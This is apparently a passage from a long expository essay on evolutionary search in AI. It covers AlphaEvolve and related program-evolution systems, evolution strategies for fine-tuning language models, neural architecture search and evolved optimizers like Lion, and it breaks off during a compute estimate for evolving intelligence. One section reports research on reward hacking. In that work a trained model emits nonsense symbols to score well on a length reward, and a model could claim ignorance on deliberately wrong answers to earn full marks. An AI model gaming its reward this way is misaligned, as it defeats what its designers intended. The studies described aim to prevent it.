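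Google now uses AlphaEvolve as a regular tool. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), it helps design the company's next AI chips, and one circuit it proposed is in their silicon. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request by 20 per cent. Outside computing, it reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent and raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network finds a workable answer from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve had been in private preview since December 2025, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and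 Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general release on July 9.

### How many candidates it takes

The number of candidates has fallen a long way since FunSearch, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

| System | Task | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One construction in combinatorics | 2,000,000 programs |
| AlphaEvolve | Matrix multiplication, other mathematics, engineering | Thousands of model samples |
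| ShinkaEvolve | Packing 26 circles into a square | 150 programs |
| The Little Scientist | Finding patterns in DNA | 2,100 model calls |

ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system from Sakana AI, designed to need few samples. It rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones before testing them, and learns during a run which of several language models to use. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, put the cost of the run in the table at about $12, or 8 cents per program. FunSearch's two million programs cost $800 to $1,400 in computing, or 0.04 to 0.07 cents each. Each ShinkaEvolve program cost more than a hundred times as much as a FunSearch one, but the whole search cost far less. This is the shift towards more thought per try that Yudkowsky expected, although the total may also be lower because packing circles is an easier problem.

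Fewer candidates do not always mean less computation. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 compute-hours testing a single candidate, so a thousand candidates could take 100,000 hours. The language model's thinking is a small part of that total, and Yudkowsky's argument for thinking hard before each test is strongest in such cases.

Some of ShinkaEvolve's efficiency came from its prompt. The standard prompt for the circle problem gives the best known result, suggests placing circles in the corners and along the edges, and names a suitable optimisation routine. Gideoni and colleagues got ShinkaEvolve's published result in three runs out of three with this prompt, and in one out of three with a prompt that contained almost no hints. Three runs are few, but a count of candidates clearly leaves out the hints the designer wrote in the prompt.

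*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that follows the scientific method. It states a hypothesis, predicts a result, writes code, tests it, and compares the result with the prediction. When progress stops, a second agent suggests a different way to see the problem. Smith counts agent calls, each of which can include a lot of reading, reasoning and preliminary testing, so 2,100 calls are more work than 2,100 FunSearch samples.

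Smith asked the system to find the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. It wrote a new algorithm that ran 11 times faster than STREME, a standard tool, and outperformed it on data for 132 proteins. On average, the new algorithm scored a real binding sequence higher than a shuffled one 84 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for STREME.

He then tested why the system worked, following a plan he had registered in advance. He compared ten versions of the loop with repeated one-shot sampling, which asks the same model the same question many times and keeps the best answer. Seven versions failed to beat it. The full scientific method scored below one-shot sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens (word fragments). The best version gave the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. On data the search had never used, the best program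 from a loop and the best one-shot program scored within 0.002 of each other.

Smith concluded that automated research of this kind is sampling, selection and remixing, and that the designers of AlphaEvolve and similar systems were right to rely on populations and an external evaluator. His results support the evaluator more directly than the populations. One-shot sampling did as well as most of his loops, even though it has no population in the evolutionary sense, since no program descends from another.

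### Simple alternatives to the loop

AlphaEvolve's successes show that a strong model, a good evaluator and an evolutionary loop work well together, but not how much the loop contributes. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with two much simpler methods. The first is independent sampling, essentially Smith's one-shot control. In the second, sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, then is shown a random selection of those that ran before writing another batch. Neither method uses scores to choose parents, only to pick the best program at the end.

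The table shows how often each simple method did at least as well as the purpose-built system named, with every method given the same budget. AIDE, in the third row, is an evolutionary system built for machine-learning competitions.

| Comparison | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, nine mathematical problems | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| AlphaEvolve's published results, same problems | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
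| AIDE, ten machine-learning competitions | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| ShinkaEvolve, ten optimisation contests | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem, so its scores are uncertain, and the budget of $20 per problem was probably far below AlphaEvolve's. Even so, ShinkaEvolve did not clearly beat random choice of parents, which a system this elaborate should do.

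Independent sampling did worse than sequential sampling on the mathematical problems and in the machine-learning competitions. It helped to show the model some earlier programs that work, which is a crude kind of inheritance. These results cast doubt on the value of carefully choosing parents by score, a step into which designers of such systems have put much of their ingenuity.

AlphaEvolve had a large lead on one mathematical problem, the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both sampling methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that iteration works better on such problems because a model's first answer rarely extends a known construction. AlphaEvolve also had more expert help, so its lead cannot be attributed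 to iteration alone.

The problem's formulation had a larger effect than the choice of method. For an inequality from Fourier analysis, every method, including AlphaEvolve, improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method they ran reached 0.3482, a further gain about twenty times as large. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and likewise found that a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem could decide whether a run succeeded. The experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months refining what they asked AlphaEvolve to do.

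Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, examined the loop one component at a time. Their baseline always takes the best program so far, uses a language model to write several changed versions, and keeps the best one if it is an improvement. This is the (1+1) EA with more offspring and a language model in place of random bit flips. They added larger archives, occasional random parents, islands, tree search and other features, for a total of 30 methods, and tested these on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million model samples.

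No method reliably beat the baseline across the twelve combinations. The best one picked a random earlier program as parent 20 per cent of the time. Its advantage was statistically significant before correction for the number of methods tested (*p* = 0.023), but not after (*p* = 0.68). The full recipe of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, came last. Individual features helped in particular cases. Random parents, for example, helped both larger models on a problem about placing points so that no three form a small triangle.

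All of Gupta's models were small, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so the study shows little about frontier models. It is evidence that the simplest kind of evolution is hard to improve on without knowing the problem, which fits the lesson of the No Free Lunch theorem. It is not evidence against evolution itself, because the baseline also mutates programs and keeps the best.

Gupta and colleagues got a modest improvement by applying selection to the methods themselves. They started twelve runs with different methods, cut them to five a quarter of the way through, two at the halfway point and one at three quarters, then ran the last one to the end. This took as much computation as five full runs. The average score was 85.75, compared with 84.35 for the best of five baseline runs. The approach works because a run that leads halfway through tends to lead at the end.

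### Letting the model run the search

If no fixed rule for choosing parents is best everywhere, the model could make the choice itself. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave this job to coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and use files over long sessions. A CORAL agent decides which earlier programs to read, what to change, when to test its work and when to submit it for an official score. It keeps notes and reusable tools in a shared folder. The system periodically prompts it to write down what it has learned, or to consider a new direction if it is stuck.

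On eleven mathematical and engineering tasks, one CORAL agent matched or beat three other evolutionary systems that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. It typically needed 5 to 20 official evaluations, while the others needed 60 to 100. Part of this difference arises because the official count excludes tests that CORAL's agents often run themselves before submitting a program. They ran such tests in 61 per cent of attempts on one scheduling task. The total number of tests therefore fell by less than the number of official evaluations.

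CORAL also provides the best evidence for keeping a population. On three tasks, Qu and colleagues compared four agents that shared their programs and notes against four that worked separately. The sharing agents beat the best of the separate agents on all three, so the gain did not come from extra computation alone. One task was to make a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible. On that task, 36 per cent of attempts built on another agent's program. These attempts set a new record 17 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for all attempts, and produced two-thirds of all records. The four sharing agents got the program down to 1,103 cycles, a single agent to 1,350, and a single agent without notes and tools to 1,601.

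*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) went further in the same direction, with an agent that keeps every idea and candidate in a database it can search in any way. The agent can apply MAP-Elites or another classical rule with a single query, or use none of them. When it stalls, it records what it has learned and stops, and a fresh agent takes over with the same database but none of the previous agent's reasoning. Such a restart made an improvement more likely after a stall of more than five candidates.

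The researchers compared five systems on the cycle-counting task at equal spending, all using the newer Claude Opus 5. EvoX is an evolutionary system that rewrites its own selection rule when progress stops. The table gives the best cycle count each system reached (lower is better).

| System | Cycles after $25 | Cycles after $100 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,098 |
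| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,148 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,187 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any of the other systems did with $100. It also matched or beat the other systems on the eleven tasks from the CORAL study, after its designers corrected one evaluator that had given high scores to programs that didn't solve the problem. In seven past programming contests, its programs would have beaten every human competitor. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

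A comparison with the earlier study suggests that the model matters more than the system around it, and that a stronger model can make up for a weaker system. With Opus 4.6, Qu and colleagues got 2,740 cycles from OpenEvolve, about twice as many as from a single CORAL agent. With Opus 5, the gap between OpenEvolve and CORAL at $100 was about 2 per cent, and EvoX was ahead of CORAL. The two studies used different budgets and settings, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

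### What the loop is still worth

The loop should matter most when a model is unlikely to get each improvement right. Suppose a solution needs six separate improvements, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. A loop that tests and keeps each improvement needs about 60 tries on average, while asking for the complete solution at once succeeds once in a million tries. If a stronger model gets each improvement right with probability 0.8, the loop becomes slightly wasteful, because it needs 7.5 tries on average and asking for complete solutions needs fewer than four.

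If the solution needs 15 improvements, as AlphaEvolve's matrix program did, the stronger model needs about 28 tries to write a complete solution in one shot, and about 19 with the loop. So a better model makes the loop unnecessary for problems of a given length, but the loop is still useful for longer ones. This assumes that a complete solution takes no more computation to write than a single improvement, which favours one-shot sampling, and that the evaluator can recognise partial progress, which favours the loop.

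The case against elaborate evolutionary systems is strong for short problems and good models. Simple sampling did about as well as they did in most of Gideoni's tests, Smith's elaborate procedure did worse than sampling, and none of Gupta's 30 methods was reliably better than always improving the best program so far. Gideoni and colleagues also cite later work on formal mathematical proofs, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment, where a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve. Designers would often gain more by working on the evaluator or the formulation than on islands and archives.

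The best evidence for the loop comes from long tasks on which agents can use each other's partial solutions. CORAL's agents set most of their records by building on each other's work. Crossover is supposed to achieve the same thing, but seldom does with blind recombination. Parallel agents do not always help, though. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran four agents together on a scheduling task, they got good solutions sooner than with one agent but saw no clear difference at equal spending. Neither CORAL nor AgentDiscover included plain repeated sampling, the simplest method, in its main comparisons, so the advantage of an agent over it is still uncertain.

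Even the most autonomous of these systems keep an archive, modify earlier work and have an external evaluator score the results. They differ from earlier systems only in that the model, rather than a fixed rule, chooses what to build on, though some newer agents also rewrite their own code. Yudkowsky predicted that a mature AI would hardly use directed evolution. AgentDiscover would be a good test of this prediction because its agent can use evolutionary rules or drop them, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not yet analysed which strategies it chooses.

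## Evolving the weights, structure and learning rules of neural networks

AlphaEvolve and similar systems evolve programs that solve a particular problem. Researchers have also applied evolutionary search to learning systems such as neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another, its structure is which units it has and how they connect, and its learning rule is the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Researchers have evolved each of these, usually while holding the others fixed. The results have depended largely on whether gradient descent could do the same job and on how much of the answer researchers had already built into the search.

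### Adjusting weights with random noise

Evolution strategies treat the weights as one long list of numbers, *θ*. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw *N* lists of random numbers, each as long as *θ*, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Call the *i*-th list *ε_i*.
2. Multiply each list by a small number *σ* and add it to *θ*. This gives *N* altered networks.
3. Score each altered network. Call the scores *F_i*.
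4. Move the weights a short distance, set by the step size *α*:

*θ* ← *θ* + *α* × (1/(*Nσ*)) × Σ *F_i* *ε_i*.

In practice, the program first subtracts the average score. It then moves the weights towards perturbations that scored above average and away from those that scored below, and discards the altered networks. The sum of these adjustments estimates the gradient of the average score of networks scattered around *θ*, rather than the gradient of the original score. This average varies smoothly even when the original score jumps.

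The estimate gets noisier as the network grows. Suppose the score rises in one direction, the gradient, and is flat in all others. A perturbation contains *d* random numbers, one for each weight, so its length is about √*d*, but its component along the gradient is typically only about 1. Almost all of it points sideways. In the weighted sum, the components along the gradient reinforce one another, because a perturbation that points backwards gets a negative weight, which turns it round. The sideways parts have nothing in common, so averaging shrinks them by a factor of √*N*. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, put the ratio of sideways movement to progress at

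√((*d* − 1)/*N*).

For 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, this is about 15,000. Making the two equal would take about 7 billion evaluations per step.

Gradient descent computes the exact gradient for a batch of data with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that leaving out the backward pass saves about two-thirds of the computation. A gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the network, however many weights it has. Evolution strategies can seldom compete with gradient descent when a useful gradient exists.

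Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch using evolution strategies with up to 1,048,576 perturbations per step. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer, the usual kind of language model, that had the same depth and width and was trained by plain gradient descent on equally large batches of data (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). It also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the evolved model also had a different design that used only 8-bit integers. Gradient descent has trouble training integer-only networks, which is a reason to use evolution strategies for them.

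### A rival to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. A video game score does not come with a gradient, so the usual methods estimate one by varying the actions at random and checking which of them go with high scores. Salimans and colleagues showed that the noise in this estimate grows with the number of actions in an episode, because the single final score depends on all of them. The noise in the estimates made by evolution strategies depends on the number of weights, but not on the length of the episode.

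The team, then at OpenAI, tested evolution strategies on simulated robots and 51 Atari games. The method beat A3C, a leading reinforcement learning algorithm, on 23 games and lost on 28. It used about three times as many game frames but a similar amount of computation. On the harder walking tasks, it needed up to eight times as much simulated experience as TRPO, another reinforcement learning method, but it needed less on some easier tasks.

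Its main advantage was that it ran well on many machines at once. If every machine has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct their perturbations, so each machine only has to send out its score, a single number. On 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes, compared with 11 hours on one 18-core machine.

Those networks had at most a few million weights. For years afterwards, most researchers assumed the noise would make the method useless on models with billions.

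### Fine-tuning language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that evolution strategies can train language models with billions of parameters. The researchers adjusted every weight of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbations per step. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. The best reinforcement learning result was a gain of 21 points, from GRPO, a standard method that samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely.

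Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, could not reproduce this lead. They ran Qiu's evolution code against a different implementation of GRPO, on two models and four tasks, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. The two teams overlap on two models for Countdown (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | Evolution strategies, Qiu | Evolution strategies, Abdi | GRPO, Qiu (best) | GRPO, Abdi |
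|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 37.3 | 53.0 | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16.8 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 37.6 |

Evolution strategies did about as well in Abdi's study as in Qiu's, or better, but GRPO scored far higher in Abdi's. The teams may have measured accuracy differently, but most likely Qiu found a large lead for evolution strategies on these models because the GRPO baseline was weak.

A third group found the two methods close. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks. After 100 steps, evolution strategies led GRPO on three tasks and trailed by 7 points on the fourth, chemistry questions. After 300 steps, they led on all four, by 1.5 to 5 points. Which method does better seems to depend on the model and on how carefully each method is tuned.

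The methods differ more in their side effects. Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. Nearly all of this movement was random drift. If every step were pure noise, the weights would travel a distance of *α*√(*dT*/*N*) in *T* steps. With their settings (*α* = 0.00075, *d* ≈ 4 billion weights and *N* = 30), this is 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, close to the 87.28 and 173.00 they measured.

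The drift does little harm to the task being trained, since any damage there lowers the score and later steps repair it, but damage to abilities that the score does not measure goes uncorrected. After Hoy's model had learned the four tasks one after another with evolution strategies, its result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO's had risen slightly. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. In Abdi's study, accuracy on Countdown levelled off after about 200 steps, but results on a test of common sense kept getting worse and ended about 10 per cent below their best value, so stopping early avoids some of the loss.

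### Why thirty perturbations can be enough

Salimans and colleagues had considered it crucial that some perturbed networks score better than their parent. Dailey and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Qiu's study, found this unnecessary when they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. Early in training, a good share of the perturbed networks beat their parent. Later, practically none did, but the parent kept improving.

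For example, suppose the parent scores 60, a random perturbation scores 52, and the same perturbation reversed scores 50. Moving that far loses 9 points either way, while the direction adds 1 point in the first case and subtracts 1 in the second. The effect of direction shrinks in proportion to the distance, but the 9-point loss shrinks with its square. A step one-tenth as long in the better direction therefore gains 0.1 and loses 0.09, for a net improvement of 0.01. Averaging 30 such steps keeps the gain at 0.1 but cuts the loss to about 0.003, because the parts of the steps that don't contribute to the gain mostly cancel out.

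Using smaller perturbations from the start produced some offspring that beat the parent, but slowed training. At that scale, chance changes in a few answers obscure the real differences between networks. The researchers also tried moving a short way towards the best of the 30 networks and ignoring the rest, which worked, but not as well as the weighted average. Evolution strategies of this kind have thus moved away from a breeder's idea of selection, since they can find a direction for improvement even when every offspring is worse than the parent.

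The sideways movement does more harm when more directions are harmful, and pretrained language models seem to have few harmful directions. *Neural Thickets* (2026), by Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola, argues that networks good at particular tasks lie densely around the pretrained weights, and cites work in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters. Thirty random perturbations are enough because gradient descent has already done most of the learning during pretraining. Sarkar's model, which was trained from scratch, did much worse with small populations.

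Researchers still disagree about how small a population can safely be. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of language models, and recommends searching only a few directions relevant to the task. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 perturbations but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 16 perturbations did nearly as well as 64. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces some failures to how programs rescale scores. With *N* = 2, the usual rescaling always turns the two scores into +1 and −1, whether they differed by one question or fifty. Turning off the rescaling rescued runs that otherwise collapsed.

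### Cheaper noise

Handling the random numbers takes up much of the computing resources needed for large models. The noise for one weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million of them, and every altered network needs its own. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, generates the noise by multiplying a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so it needs only 8,192. Each perturbation made this way is very restricted, but adding many together removes the restriction. With large populations, training ran about a hundred times faster than with ordinary noise, at up to 91 per cent of the speed of simply running the model. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the shortcut makes the estimate only about 0.1 per cent noisier for a matrix of this size. They also halved the number of evaluations per perturbation. Given the same time, their version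 did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune RWKV-7, a language model with 14 billion parameters, for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. The model's accuracy rose from 13 to 30 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, from 7 to 33 on a second and from 11 to 13 on a third. GRPO did not fit in memory at that size. RWKV-7 has a recurrent design that needs little memory per answer, which leaves room for more perturbations. On Qwen transformers, which are closer to what most developers use, EGGROLL and GRPO did about equally well.

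Searching fewer numbers also avoids the noise. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI took three models already trained by gradient descent, kept their weights fixed, and evolved only the proportions in which to mix them, layer by layer. One model was good at Japanese and the other two at mathematics. The mixture solved about 52 per cent of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, while none of the originals solved more than 30 per cent.

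### The claim about reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also claimed that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers. The score depended only on how far the answer's length was from that of the shortest correct answer, not on whether it was right. Under GRPO, the model sometimes learned to reply with a few nonsensical symbols. A strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented this. None of the runs with evolution strategies produced the nonsense, even though they had no such penalty.

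Evolution strategies also changed the model's behaviour about half as much as GRPO with a penalty did, at a similar score (0.92 against 0.91). But this evidence comes from one task and one model, with four runs per setting, and nonsense symbols are a crude exploit.

The proposed explanation is that evolution strategies score many perturbed copies of a network instead of a single network. An exploit that needs precise weights stops working when the weights are perturbed, so it adds little to the score. This is plausible, but scoring many copies does not prevent an exploit that all of them can carry out.

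Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, describe one such exploit in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They used evolution strategies to train models to report whether they know an answer. They warn that if the score rewards only accurate reports, a model can get full marks by answering every question wrongly and saying each time that it does not know. To prevent this, their score gives one point for a correct answer and another for an accurate report. Before training with this score, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was wrong on 54 per cent of the questions it said it knew. Afterwards, it was wrong on 30 per cent.

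### Growing a network's structure

Random noise can change a network's weights slightly, but the network's structure is discrete because units can only be added whole. For a long time, evolution therefore looked like the natural way to search over structures.

In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves weights and structure together. People supply the task, the inputs and the outputs. The first networks connect inputs directly to outputs, and mutations then change a weight, add a connection, or insert a new unit into an existing connection. NEAT deals with two difficulties that had troubled earlier attempts:

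- Crossover between networks of different shapes tends to produce nonsense, because the program cannot tell which parts correspond. NEAT gives every new connection a serial number when it first appears, and lines up the two parents by these numbers.
- A new unit usually makes a network worse until its weights have adapted, which puts a fitness valley in front of nearly every structural improvement. NEAT groups similar networks into species that compete mainly among themselves, so a new structure has time to improve before it meets the best of the old ones.

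One standard control problem is to balance two poles on a moving cart without knowing their speeds. NEAT solved it in about 33,000 evaluations, compared with about 169,000 for the best earlier method. Its networks had only a few units.

Image classifiers are much larger, and evaluating each design means training a network. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) made this practical by fixing most of the design. Every network was a stack of small modules, called cells, of two types, and all cells of a type were identical. Evolution chose only the inputs and operations within each type. Each cell combined earlier results in five steps, and each step took two inputs and applied one of eight standard operations to each. This still left about 3 × 10^29 ways to fill in the two cell types, counting duplicates. Gradient descent trained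 the weights.

The algorithm kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, changed one input or operation in the copy, trained the copy, and removed the oldest network. Because the algorithm removed the oldest network instead of the worst, a design could not survive on one lucky score and lasted only if its descendants also did well when trained from scratch.

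One evolutionary search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs over roughly seven days, using about 3,150 GPU-days in total, or nearly four GPU-hours per network. It produced AmoebaNet-A, the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-designed ones. After researchers enlarged it by hand, AmoebaNet-A correctly classified 83.9 per cent of the photographs in the ImageNet collection, a record at the time. In a comparison with five runs of each method, evolution found good designs sooner than reinforcement learning, but the two performed about equally well by the end. Both did better than random search.

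### What random search revealed

A year later, Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search more fairly. Their first version picks designs at random and stops training the unpromising ones early. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, it found a network with an error rate of 2.85 per cent, compared with the published 2.89 per cent for ENAS, a leading search method based on reinforcement learning. The two also scored about the same on a language task, at 56.4 and 56.3 (lower is better). DARTS, which makes the choice of operations continuous so that gradient descent can search it, still did somewhat better.

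In their second version, all candidates share one set of weights instead of being trained separately. Sharing weights reduces the compute for a search to roughly that of training one network, whereas the first generation of methods took thousands of GPU-days. This version set a record on the language task and came close to DARTS on images.

These experiments used the DARTS set of designs, which is similar but not identical to the one in Real's study. Real and colleagues found that evolution beat random search on their set, although their random search trained every candidate in full. So the result does not prove that evolution contributed nothing to AmoebaNet. But random picks can match a sophisticated search only if good designs are common among the candidates. They were common because people had used years of experience with image classifiers to choose the operations, the repeated cells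 and the overall layout. Most of the design knowledge was in this representation, and the search made the last, smaller improvements.

In 2017, Real and another group at Google had given evolution less help, starting from networks with no hidden layers and letting mutation build everything else. The best network reached 94.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its error rate of 5.4 per cent was nearly twice that of Li and Talwalkar's random search two years later, though training methods had also improved by then.

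Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on architecture search from leading conferences. None came with enough code and settings to reproduce its results exactly, and most reported only the best network, apparently from a single search. Some of the differences between methods in this period may therefore have been due to luck.

Language models now write the mutations here too. In 2025, Yixiu Liu and colleagues described ASI-Arch, in which language-model agents propose changes to a network's attention layers (the parts that relate words in a text to one another), write the code, train small test models and study the results. People again supplied the starting point, a design called DeltaNet, and this time also the published research from which the mutations came. In 1,773 experiments, the agents found 106 designs that beat DeltaNet and similar baselines. The search took about 20,000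 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of what one AmoebaNet experiment had used.

### Evolving the learning rule

In AutoML-Zero, published in 2020, Esteban Real, Chen Liang and two colleagues tried to evolve learning programs using as little human knowledge as possible. Each candidate program had three functions: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. All three started empty. Mutations inserted, deleted or altered instructions, which were chosen from about 65 basic mathematical operations. These included operations such as adding two vectors, but not neural networks or gradients.

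Good programs are so rare in such a space that, even for a trivial task, as few as one random program in 10^12 may work. Random search fell further behind evolution as the tasks got harder, the reverse of what Li and Talwalkar saw among carefully chosen designs. The search was feasible only because the programs and tasks were so small that each processor core could test thousands of candidates a second.

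Evolution produced linear models, and later a two-layer neural network that trained itself by gradient descent, including the backward pass. Gradient descent usually outperforms evolutionary search. In longer runs, evolution added techniques that researchers already knew, such as normalising gradients and averaging the weights over the course of training. On simple tasks made from CIFAR-10, in which a program has to tell two kinds of object apart, the best evolved program was right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network. By 2020, people could build larger networks that were much more accurate.

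In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google, including Real and Liang, applied the approach to the narrower question of how a program should change the weights, given the gradient. They started from AdamW, the most common rule, instead of an empty program, and used about 3,000 days of computing time on Google's TPU chips. Rules that did best on small test models often failed on larger ones, so the researchers tested the best rules on progressively bigger tasks.

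The winning program was cluttered, and they simplified it in stages:

1. They deleted instructions that had no effect on the result. One computed a hyperbolic cosine and stored it in a variable that the program overwrote before using it.
2. They removed two instructions that limited the gradient and took its arcsine, after tests showed that the program did as well without them.
3. They noticed that three instructions together divided a number by its own absolute value. This leaves only its sign, +1 or −1.
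4. They rewrote two entangled averages as one running average of past gradients, *m*.

What remained is the Lion optimizer. With gradient *g*, weights *w*, learning rate *η* and a constant *λ* that keeps the weights small, and with its standard settings, each step is:

*w* ← *w* − *η* (sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*) + *λw*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Apart from the *λ* term, every weight moves by the same amount, and the gradients determine only whether it goes up or down. Lion keeps one running average for each weight, while AdamW keeps two, so Lion uses less memory. Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 2 percentage points for some models and cut computation by up to a factor of five for one kind of large-scale image pretraining. The advantage shrank when each step used a small batch of data. Jean Kaddour and colleagues later compared several supposedly faster training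 methods on language models, using a fixed amount of computation, and found that Lion's advantage disappeared once they gave the ordinary method a proper learning-rate schedule.

More recent work has improved both learning rules and the code that carries them out. In 2025, AlphaEvolve sped up one of the operations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent without changing the learning rule. Even a 1 per cent saving on a frontier training run is worth a great deal of money, and the evaluator only had to time the code and check that its results were still correct.

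Gradient descent is now a strong competitor to evolution for finding learning rules. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind expressed the rule as a neural network instead of a program. This let them use gradient descent, which can't be applied to a rule written as code, for a search that had seemed to need evolution. A population of agents learned to play games by the rule, and the researchers adjusted it so that the agents learned better. The resulting rule beat every existing hand-designed rule on the Atari games and also did well on games not used to discover it.

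## How much computation it would take to evolve general intelligence

A generally intelligent program would be far larger than anything AutoML-Zero evolved, and each test would take much longer. Some philosophers and engineers have nevertheless argued that a large enough evolutionary search could produce one, even if the people running it understood almost nothing about intelligence. Biological evolution has produced general intelligence once, so researchers can estimate how much computation that took.

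### An existence proof and a method

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can probably produce it too "before long", by which he meant within centuries. Evolution works without foresight, so designers who have some should be much faster.

Chalmers noted that one could resist this argument by saying that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck, or that its history might have been too complex for anyone to duplicate. He still thought the argument made a reasonable case, but he drew no conclusion about method. He named artificial evolution as one of several routes. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

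*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. According to the argument from problem difficulty, blind evolution's success suggests that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned this way in the 1970s, pointing out that birds, bats and insects showed flight to be possible before people managed it. According to the more specific argument from evolutionary algorithms, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to us. Whether that is true depends on how much computation evolution used.

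### Counting the neurons

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the total as follows, and Bostrom repeated the calculation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

1. Count only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry of cells again.
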